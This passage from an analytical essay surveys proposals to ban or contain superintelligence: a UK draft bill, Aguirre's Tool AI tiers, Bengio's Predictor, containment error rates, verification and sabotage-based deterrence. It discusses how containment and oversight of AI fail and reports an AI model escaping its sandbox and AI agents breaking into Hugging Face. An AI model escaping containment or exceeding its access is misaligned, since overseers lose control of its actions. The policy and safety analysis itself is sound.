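The draft also limits a developer's ability to argue that they were being careful. Developing superintelligence would be a crime if done intentionally or through reckless disregard of the risk. Someone who does it intentionally can't plead that the work was meant to be beneficial or that it followed a safety code. When a court decides whether someone was reckless, it must consider any extra precautions, but not those designed "to manage risks arising from, rather than to prevent" the development of superintelligence. A court would therefore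 consider a developer's decision to leave hacking manuals out of the training data, but not an off switch or alignment research. The draft would write into criminal law the shift that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum proposed, from making AGI safe to preventing it, without waiting for a proof.

ControlAI deals with the demarcation problem by dividing what leads to superintelligence into three parts:

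- **Resources**, chiefly computing power. The largest suppliers would have to keep registers of their customers, and any supplier would have to report a suspected offence.
- **Skills** that an AI system exercises with little human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers would have to take precautions against materially improving any of them.
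- **Accelerants**, meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names automated AI research and bans it outright.

The rules on skills could greatly restrict ordinary AI development, because a model that gets better at writing software probably also gets better at breaking into it. If someone's work materially improved one of the listed skills, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk of superintelligence, though prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable developer wouldn't have taken that risk. The draft sets no limit on training compute, so developers would have to wait for ministers' regulations to learn how much improvement was too much.

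The ban on automated research would also cover AI systems that redesign the training of other AI systems, which is much of what an automated alignment researcher would do. People who hope that AI will solve alignment during a pause would lose that option. But the research counts as automated only if no person has specified or approved its aims and methods before each important stage. For the four skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it has no such clause for research. A company might stay within the law by paying someone to approve whatever the AI proposed, unless a court decided that this wasn't real approval.

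The penalties are harsher than in the American bill. Anyone who developed superintelligence or intentionally engaged in automated AI research could go to prison for life. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order its models and code destroyed.

The bill has little chance of passing. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons says these very rarely become law. The government won't support it but is considering narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day Sobel presented the bill. In February, Lord Leong, a government spokesman in the House of Lords, had acknowledged that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, but stressed that there was considerable debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel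 hopes the bill will at least force ministers to deal with the threat. He belongs to a group of more than 125 parliamentarians who back ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, though they don't necessarily all support a ban.

The American bill is also unlikely to pass, because Republicans controlled Congress when its sponsors released it and have struggled to agree on much milder rules.

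### How permanent a permanent ban is

A later Congress or Parliament could repeal either ban by passing another law, without evidence that superintelligence had become safe. A "permanent" ban might therefore be easier to end than the Future of Life Institute's prohibition would be if a government followed its two conditions.

A legislature could put those conditions into a statute. It could still repeal the statute, but members who wanted to do so would have to claim that scientists and the public had agreed, or admit that they were going ahead without that agreement. A conditional ban would also deal better with doubt about an impossibility proof than an unconditional ban, which would forbid superintelligence even if someone found a fatal mistake in the proof. The conditional ban would last if the proof was sound and scientists recognised this, but if the proof failed, the ban could end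 without anyone having to abandon its purpose.

The blunter wording has some merit, though. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would have every reason to create the appearance of a consensus, so a government that was nearly sure of the proof might sensibly leave out any condition that a consensus could satisfy.

### Slowing down instead

Most people in the industry who want restraint ask for something milder than a ban, as Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* do. Sanders thinks this isn't enough. When he introduced the bill, he said that somebody racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal".

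He is right if alignment is impossible. Suppose developers would reach an uncontrollable level of AI in four years, and halving their speed would give them eight. Slowing down would prevent the disaster if alignment takes six years to solve, but would only delay it by four years if alignment is impossible. Amodei and Sanders could agree about how dangerous AI is now and still recommend different policies, because Amodei believes that safe AI is possible.

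The sponsors also object to companies deciding for themselves when to slow down. Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders's office listed earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became unsafe, and said none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That was harsh on OpenAI, which had paused frontier training the month before, although OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume, and the pause ended within weeks.

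Some people who fear superintelligence do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He has also called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between the United States and China.

### Benefits and rivals

One objection to a ban is that it gives up enormous benefits to avoid a danger that nobody has demonstrated. Trump told the United Nations that he wouldn't stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Casar answers that the bill leaves most AI alone, and he is enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. This is a good answer for the next few years, when less powerful AI could supply many of the benefits. It is weaker over a century, because some benefits may need superintelligence, and a permanent ban would give those up.

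The case for a permanent ban depends on whether the proof is correct. If every superintelligence would eventually destroy humanity, people could enjoy its benefits only by accepting extinction later. If the proof is wrong and research could make superintelligence safe, a permanent ban might be one of the worst mistakes in history. The existing impossibility results don't come close to settling which is true, so they are a poor basis for making a ban permanent. The ordinary evidence of danger may well justify a ban that could be lifted.

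Critics also argue that a ban in one country would let another take the lead. Trump's version, quoted in Roll Call, is "whoever wins superintelligence wins". That can be true only if the winner can control what it has built. If nobody can, a country loses nothing by dropping out of the race, but it doesn't become safe either, because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt in the United States alone would gain only about six months. The UK draft would have even less effect by itself, since it wouldn't apply to work done wholly abroad.

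The sponsors of both bills accept this, and each bill would require its government to seek an international ban. In the United States, the new department would pursue agreements with other countries, helped by the State Department. Sanders compares this task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Under the more detailed ControlAI draft, British ministers would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting with other countries in each half of the year, and report annually on their progress towards a treaty. In case these efforts fail, they would also have to plan for a superintelligence built abroad and test those plans in an exercise every six months.

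## Building limited AI tools instead of AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to "close the Gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and developers to build what he calls Tool AI instead, which can be very capable but stays under people's control. The American and British bills are mostly about what developers may not build. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, but the essay gives his own views.

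### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition of AGI, because people differ enormously in ability and a machine may be far better than them at one task and far worse at another. He instead defines AGI by its autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, a standard no single person meets.

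He would allow systems with one or two of the three properties, because people can still stay in charge if any one is missing. A self-driving car acts by itself and may drive well, but it can't do anything else. A model that answers expert questions on every subject still needs somebody to act on the answers. A personal assistant that does many things independently, but none of them very well, is fairly easy to supervise. A system with all three could replace people entirely, and they would struggle to stop it if its aims differed from theirs.

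Aguirre doesn't claim that tools are safe. He compares tools to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. An AI with expert knowledge of viruses would need strict regulation even if it were narrow and never acted on its own.

### Caps, liability and tiers

He proposes two caps on computation. No model's output could depend on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. No model had reached the first cap when he wrote, and it is a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. The total includes the computation used to generate any AI-written training data, so a developer couldn't avoid the cap by training a huge model and using its output to train a small one.

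How much the speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second allows depends on how a model works. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to keep pace with human thought, so one connected system could include at least 10,000 such models. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, probably used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP per puzzle on a test where people take 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle. To match their speed, o3 would need about 10^20 FLOP per second, so a single copy would use the entire limit.

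Like the treaty's limits, both caps would become weaker as methods improved, so regulators would have to keep lowering them.

The chips themselves could help with enforcement. Many phones already block unapproved operating systems, and AI chips could similarly block connections to chips that aren't on an approved list. They could also stop working unless a licensing body kept renewing their permission, so the body could switch off a model by letting that permission lapse.

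Because regulation takes years to write, Aguirre would start with liability. Anyone who built or ran a highly autonomous, general and capable AI would be strictly liable for the harm it did, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault. Liability would also be joint and several, so all the companies responsible would be liable and would have to divide the damages among themselves. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the compute the caps allow.

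Strict liability has a limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns. To take invented numbers, suppose an AI agent earns its maker $3 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. But if the company is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is only $2 billion, so it still profits. The threat of prison would change some executives' minds, though not if they expected a catastrophe to leave no courts behind. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest risks, and he wants a licensing system to take over:

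| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, with a kill switch nobody can remove and alignment with human values |
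| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Banned | Banned |

Countries could agree to lift the ban on the top tier later.

### Why AGI would absorb power

Aguirre argues that AGI would take power away from whoever built it, although companies and governments pursue it partly because they expect it to make them powerful. His later paper, *Control Inversion*, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, predicts that more autonomous AI will "less and less bestow power" and "more and more absorb power".

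Much of this could happen without a rebellion. A chief executive whose rivals take advice from AGIs has to do the same or fall behind. The advice keeps proving good, so she keeps following it, until her job consists of approving what the AGI recommends. A general whose enemy uses AGI would be under the same pressure.

Aguirre also argues that people couldn't control a superintelligence. He compares this to running a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast. In *Control Inversion* he defines meaningful control as being able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks this is essentially unattainable with superintelligence, partly because control is adversarial and a superintelligence would be better at strategy than people are.

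The comparison with a company is less decisive than it looks. Shareholders can dismiss managers without understanding most of what their company does, but they rely on courts, auditors and other managers who are about as capable as those they want to remove. People who wanted to dismiss a superintelligence would have no such allies unless they trusted other AIs. So the argument is fairly strong if the superintelligence resists, and weaker if it wants to obey.

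If Aguirre is right, the AI would win a race to superintelligence, so even a selfish government would have a reason to stop. But people also face pressure to delegate decisions to AI tools. An executive who accepts every recommendation from an advice-only program has handed over her decisions as completely as if it acted on its own. Keeping AI passive lets her refuse a recommendation but doesn't ensure that she will.

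### Services and predictors

Two designs aim to provide most of AGI's benefits without an autonomous agent. One is comprehensive AI services, which Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed in a 2019 report. Each service takes on a limited task with limited time and resources, delivers a result and stops. One service might propose designs for a bridge, a second check them for faults and a third estimate their costs, and an engineer would then choose a design. Other services would develop new services. Together, the services could eventually do almost anything, including AI research, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

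The evidence for individual tools is stronger than the evidence that a collection of them could replace AGI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, as Aguirre notes, so a narrow system can be superhuman with relatively little training compute. Developers also combine models with search engines, calculators and other models that check their work. These combinations are more capable than a single model, but many are also more autonomous. Nobody has built a collection that covers most human work, so nobody knows whether it would stay a set of services or, as Yampolskiy fears, act as an AGI.

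Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI can be as general as AGI, but it has no goals of its own. Bengio and his co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), both to help scientists and to act as a guardrail on AI agents. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe its main component, the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. They worry that a model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding a model for answers people like teaches it to influence them. Their design tries to avoid both problems:

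1. Before training, a program relabels the data. "This drug works" becomes "a certain author wrote, on a certain date, that this drug works". The Predictor then has to explain why people write things, and doesn't learn to write as they do.
2. During training, the Predictor improves only by explaining a fixed set of data. Its developers never reward it for what happens after somebody acts on a prediction.
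3. In use, the guardrail asks the Predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of some specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause the specified harm despite the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Before any training, the possible Predictors are sorted into groups with similar prediction error. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in a group. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were a million, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

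The algebra is simple, so the main question is whether $R$ and $C$ are small. Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, for a chatbot to harm 100 users, the guardrail has to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, a share of 10^-20000 would make all 10,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. In practice, one false belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could cause thousands of these mistakes at once.

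$C$ is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues reason that training doesn't reward the Predictor for causing harm, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. But if very accurate Predictors tended to have hidden goals, training for accuracy could favour dangerous ones by accident. They accept that nobody can directly compute $R$ or $C$.

Nearly all the evidence for Scientist AI in late 2026 is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling program must do but don't give a complete algorithm, and they leave experiments to future work. They suggest one useful experiment, training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, though finding none wouldn't prove it.

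### Would a coding agent be legal?

A typical coding agent of 2026 is a general language model connected to a code editor, a command line and the internet. A programmer describes a feature, and the agent writes the code, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again until it has a result to present. Aguirre lists "advanced coding assistants" among his examples of Tool AI, but this agent seems to have all three of his properties.

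A coding agent has strong autonomy, which Aguirre defines as the ability to carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions that matter in the real world, with little human oversight. He counts GPT-4 as strongly general, and a model of that kind inside the agent can also draft contracts or plan a holiday. The agent is therefore not narrow, even though its developer might argue that it only writes software. Aguirre also counts o3 as strong in intelligence, and the best models of 2026 are better.

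The agent therefore belongs in tier RT-3. Its developer would need approval before training the model and, before releasing it, a safety case that guaranteed a limit on the risk. Nobody can currently supply such a safety case for a model like this, so the rules would in effect ban the agent. Aguirre was presumably thinking of assistants more like those that suggest a few lines of code for a programmer to accept.

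The developer could try to get into RT-2 by making the agent ask permission before running each command. That might not be enough, because autonomy also counts as strong if somebody can easily make the system act alone. A company can prevent this fairly well while it keeps the model on its own servers, but once people can download the model, anyone can remove the requirement to ask. So the same agent might be legal as an online service but illegal as a download.

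Aguirre's liability rules would lead to a different result. An agent whose model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train could qualify for the low-compute exemption, whatever its properties. DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would easily qualify. Until the licensing system was in place, a company could sell a fairly capable coding agent under ordinary liability. That exemption looks too generous now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

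### Turning tools into agents

The coding agent illustrates the main objection to Aguirre's proposal, that tools easily become agents and companies have good reason to convert them. Early language models were tools partly because they were unreliable. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 54% of the time, so somebody has to watch it. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time, and the person watching soon stops. Better models can therefore become more autonomous in practice even if nobody redesigns them.

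Bengio's Predictor has a similar weakness. Somebody could repeatedly ask it which action would most likely achieve a goal and have a second program carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover agents built on top of the Predictor, and that such agents need their own safety cases. The guardrail doesn't rule out this use, because it is separate code that an owner could delete.

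The commercial objection to building only tools is just as serious. According to Aguirre, AI companies don't expect people to pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but they do expect employers to pay that much to replace a worker. On that view, a company that sold only tools would give up the larger market.

He concedes that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models with little ability to plan, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Such models would be less useful, since a doctor, for example, often wants to know exactly what to do. Anyone who obtained a copy of one could also retrain it.

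The law could instead treat a tool as an agent if it is easy to convert into one, as Aguirre's definition of autonomy does. This closes the loophole but bans much of what he wants to keep. He promises "smart and general passive 'oracles'", yet an expert-level language model that anyone can convert with a short program would be in RT-3 along with the agents. Only narrow systems, weaker general ones, and passive experts that their developers tightly control would clearly remain legal.

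Aguirre responds to the commercial objection by arguing that his rules would change which systems are profitable. Building a system from many understandable parts takes more work than training one huge network, but it becomes the practical choice if the caps rule out the huge network. Strict liability would also make agents more expensive than tools. Voters might support the rules too. Aguirre cites economic models by Anton Korinek and collaborators in which automation raises wages up to a point, after which they collapse as AI replaces people altogether.

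These replies are reasonable, but they all rely on the law. The objection holds when developers limit themselves to tools voluntarily, because others can build agents and take their customers. Tool AI therefore can't replace a ban on AGI, although it could make a ban easier to accept.

### If the gates could never open

Aguirre writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". He adds in a footnote that the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics, and that he hopes some carefully built general intelligence could be provably safe. His proposal works whether or not such a system is possible, because it assumes only that AGI is too dangerous *now*. Countries could later raise the caps, and developers could apply for an RT-3 licence once they had the evidence.

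Aguirre defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure together with a reason to believe it, so a proof that nobody can be certain of an AGI's safety wouldn't rule one out. An AGI with a small, well-supported risk could still qualify. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a proof that any algorithm which labels every agent safe or unsafe is wrong about at least one. The paper rejects testing only a small class of agents, because somebody would have to decide which agents belong in it. But, as with the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues, a regulator could refuse whatever it couldn't assess, so this result doesn't rule out approving an AGI either.

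If regulators authorised only systems with a risk below 10%, a proof that the risk can't fall below that level would mean that no application under RT-3 could succeed, and the tier would become a second ban.

The proof would also undermine one of Aguirre's arguments. He says waiting is much better than rushing because, once AGI is safe, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". If it can never be safe, people permanently lose whatever only AGI could provide. Aguirre thinks this is surprisingly little. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as saying that models like GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. That would cover a long pause but not a permanent ban.

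Tools just short of AGI would also become harder to justify. During a pause, they might help researchers solve alignment, which would be worth some risk. If alignment is impossible, that benefit disappears, and a government might sensibly set the caps lower.

Some tools might be as dangerous as AGI, depending on what the proof covered. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is about systems that deliberate, so it might not apply to a Predictor that only estimates probabilities. Landry and Ellen's argument is about machinery that maintains itself without people. It could apply to a large enough collection of Drexler's services, running every mine and chip factory, even if a regulator had correctly placed each service in one of Aguirre's lower tiers.

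## Containment and designs restricted so that they can be verified

Aguirre proposes keeping people in charge by leaving autonomy, generality or intelligence out of AI systems. Developers could instead build a system with all three and restrict what it can access.

If somebody proved that alignment was impossible, containment would be the obvious fallback, because it doesn't depend on the AGI having good goals. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, observe that an AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. A container may also be easier to reason about than the system inside it. For example, if a code interpreter has no way to send email, no program run in it can send one. Containment would therefore remain an option after a proof that nobody can give an AGI the right goals, but not after a proof that the risk stays high however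 people design *and oversee* AGI.

### Why a safer box is a less useful one

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied the Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They chose this narrow case because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved harder than expected, and found that even an oracle presents considerable challenges.

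An oracle's answers also affect the world. Suppose engineers have two designs for a bridge, have checked that both would stand, and ask an oracle which to build. Whatever its goals, the oracle can do no harm beyond picking the worse of two sound designs. Containment is perfect for that decision, but the engineers had to do most of the work themselves. If they let the oracle give 20 yes-or-no answers, it can choose among about a million designs, which is too many to check beforehand, and a page of text has more possible versions than there are atoms in the observable universe.

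People then have to judge the answer after they see it. This works well when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, like the solution to a crossword, but not for a new drug that might do harm in 20 years or for advice on running an economy, which are the kinds of answers that would make a superintelligence worth building. Haider, citing Bostrom, notes in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete isolation would sacrifice the AI's benefits, while even a minimal communication channel leaves it some influence.

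### Accepting a small error rate

Haider argues that people can't attain complete control of an AI, which would require them to fully predict its actions and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. The argument repeats Yampolskiy's order to disobey and the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues. It also uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. Haider imagines an AI, Deep Thought 1.0, that has to design a more powerful successor but acts only when it can prove that the results will be good. To approve the successor, it would have to trust the successor's proofs, but Löb's theorem implies that it can't justify that trust.

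This is an obstacle for an AI that keeps redesigning itself, but much less of one for containment. People could check the successor using stronger axioms, or forbid the redesign. Containment also requires less than complete control, just as an aquarium keeper can't predict where a shark will swim but knows it will stay in the tank.

Haider advises giving up on perfection, accepting "a small but non-zero error rate" and focusing on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour. Engineers treat most technologies this way, because they can usually recover from a failure. But if one failure may be impossible to recover from, the error rate has to stay small for as long as anyone runs the system.

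Suppose that containment has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, and that any failure would be final. By the formula for a constant yearly risk, the chance of at least one failure is then about 10% in a century and about 63% in a thousand years. The result changes a good deal with the number of systems and with how many failures people can recover from:

| Invented case | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
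|---|---|---|---|
| One system, every failure final | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| One system, nine failures in ten recoverable | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 independent systems, every failure final | 63% | over 99.9% | practically certain |

The middle row supports Haider's emphasis on detection, since catching nine failures in ten reduces the risk as much as making containment ten times less likely to fail. The bottom row is more worrying. Even if 100 companies could each truthfully tell a regulator that their containment was 99.9% reliable each year, the world would probably not last a decade. A regulator would have to limit the combined risk from all companies. Keeping the total risk below 1% over a thousand years would require a combined failure rate of about one in 100,000 per year.

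Even a rate of 0.1% a year would be hard to confirm. By the rule of thumb for testing airliners, a tester would need about 3,000 years of operation without a failure, perhaps from 300 systems running for ten years each. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, this test would have a 95% chance of causing the catastrophe it was supposed to rule out. The present rate is probably far higher, because an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in August 2026, although that failure was recoverable.

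A small error rate therefore seems acceptable only for a few systems running for a short time. That may be enough if AGI is not yet safe, because researchers could use the time to lower the rate. If AGI can never be made safe, containment might still allow people to run one AGI for ten years, at a risk of 1% in the example, and then destroy it, although by then they would have come to depend on it.

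### Machines that always halt

Developers could restrict themselves to kinds of AI that they can prove safe, instead of trying to contain an arbitrary AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But they point out that engineers can build an unlimited number of aligned systems by starting with a few components proved to be aligned and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment. In their view, alignment should be built into the architecture, not added to a finished model.

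They assume that somebody has written a judge, a program that looks at an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The question is whether a given AI will always satisfy it. This is decidable for a simple neural network, because its input has a fixed length and it always finishes after a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar steps. A tester could run the network on every possible input and give each input and output to the judge. But an input of $L$ bits has $2^L$ possible values, so at eight bits per character, testing every 40-character question would take about $10^{96}$ runs.

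Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the AI is in use and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless stock answer. Every output the user sees then passes the judge, whatever the network produces. This is another form of containment with the same trade-off, because a strict judge will often replace the network's output with the stock answer.

The guarantee breaks when somebody puts the model in a loop, as every AI agent does. An agent may never finish, in which case the judge never gets a final output to inspect. The judge also examines one output at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can add up to something unacceptable. To restore decidability, Melo and colleagues want every agent to reach a final state within a limited number of steps and never leave it. They compare this to mortality. A counter could enforce the limit, or the agent's goal could include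 a cost that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward:

$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is the penalty for having run for time $t$. The counter looks like the better option, because the penalty stops an AI only if the AI pursues $U$, the goal its designers wrote down, and they were still trying to establish whether it does.

A machine that always halts can still be dangerous, as missile guidance software is. Melo and colleagues say that their proposal makes alignment decidable without solving it, and that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty. A property can also be decidable even if checking it would outlast the universe. Melo and colleagues suggest limits of around $2^{80}$ steps. Even at one operation per step, following a single run that long would take about $10^{24}$ operations, as much as the largest training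 run that Scher and colleagues' treaty would normally allow.

The permitted class also may not contain an AGI. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) claims to prove that any formal system expressive enough for AGI will behave in ways that are undecidable and irreducible, which roughly means that nobody can find out what it will do faster than by running it. Undecidability isn't much of a problem for Melo and colleagues, because a machine with a step limit can do anything that an unlimited machine can do in that many steps, and people manage to be intelligent within a finite lifetime. Irreducibility is a harder problem, because a step limit doesn't give testers a faster way to predict what the machine will do. If the only way to learn what an AGI will do is to run it, a tester has to simulate both the AGI and its surroundings accurately.

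### Proofs about a model of the world

The most ambitious version of this approach is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the name for any design with these parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a **safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
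- a **verifier**, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For a machine that makes DNA to order, the specification would forbid sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. The world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each order was below a set limit. A proven upper limit on the probability of harm counts as a guarantee. The programme therefore aims to produce a risk estimate with a provable margin of error, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum said nobody had.

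Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone can't provide assurance that an AI system is safe, and they compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later helped cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade.

Tegmark and Omohundro would deploy only AGI that consists of proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Chips would be designed to run nothing else. The plan relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. One program that checks proofs in nearly any branch of mathematics is only 300 lines long. No AI could prove a falsehood, however intelligent it was, so people could let an untrusted AI write both the code and the proof, as long as it didn't write the checker.

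Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the deployed AGI to be a neural network, because today's networks are too messy to verify. Other software would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark described a small success in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated tool turned a network that had learned to add into a Python program, and a verifier proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. This method is still a long way from working on an AGI. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that an AI might need to be an AGI before it could turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. They hope that a separate AI with access to the network could do this earlier.

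The halting-problem theorem doesn't rule out chips that reject unverified programs. The more serious objection to verification is that a proof about a model applies to the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with the rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who noted that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

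Goertzel's point is the easiest to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues note that current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and the specification could require the AI to stay within those conditions. But they admit that nobody can determine from physics alone whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

Their main reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that someone has proved safe in the model stays safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

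$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

The containment calculation applies here too. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million and the AI takes one step a second, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is 92% after a day and 7% after 30 days. The real chance could be much higher, since most errors in the model would be harmless, but nobody would have proved it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying a system for a limited period and then shutting it down unless it passes again. That makes each proof easier, but the risk still accumulates across periods.

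They also argue that if an AI can plan a takeover reliably, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because the verifier's model must cover every plan that might work, while the AI needs to understand only one that does. An AI could also cause a disaster it never planned, as in Landry and Ellen's argument.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue more generally that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every situation consistent with some axioms has a proof from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, some situation consistent with the axioms violates it, and a capable AGI may find that situation. This is a good reason to insist on proof for software. In biology, however, the axioms might be so incomplete that they allow disasters real cells could never produce, in which case we would learn very little about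 the danger from the lack of a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues' last reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators can challenge them. They are right, and this is an advantage over testing. But they add that if nobody can model the world accurately enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then ensuring this is presumably impossible by any method. This suggests a better way to prove impossibility than using the halting problem. Somebody would have to prove that any model good enough to certify an AGI must leave out something that matters. Such a proof would support the no-guarantee reading, but it wouldn't show that the minimum risk is high.

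The programme could still be useful even if no AGI ever qualified. Dalrymple and colleagues list data-centre software that provably respects legal limits on computing power, and they think proofs each side can check for itself would help countries that don't trust one another. The world model for this task has to cover chips and the programs they run, which engineers understand far better than cells or economies. A government that had given up on safe AGI could use such proofs to enforce a ban.

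## Deterring rivals by threat of sabotage

A government that had given up on safe AGI would still have to stop other governments from building it. Scher and colleagues' treaty would do this with inspectors, but only among countries willing to sign. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how states might hold back without a treaty, because each expects its rivals to sabotage any project that might give it superintelligence first. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

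### The threat

If one state alone controlled a superintelligence, it might develop weapons that made everybody else's nuclear missiles useless. If it lost control of the superintelligence, everybody would be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that other powerful states would rather disable such a project than wait to see how it turned out.

They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that a recursion could turn a small lead into one that nobody could close. They also think AI projects are currently easy to attack. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily,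 and security at most companies is lax.

The attacks would follow an escalation ladder:

1. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run;
2. open cyberattacks;
3. physical attacks on data centres;
4. wider hostilities, including attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI.

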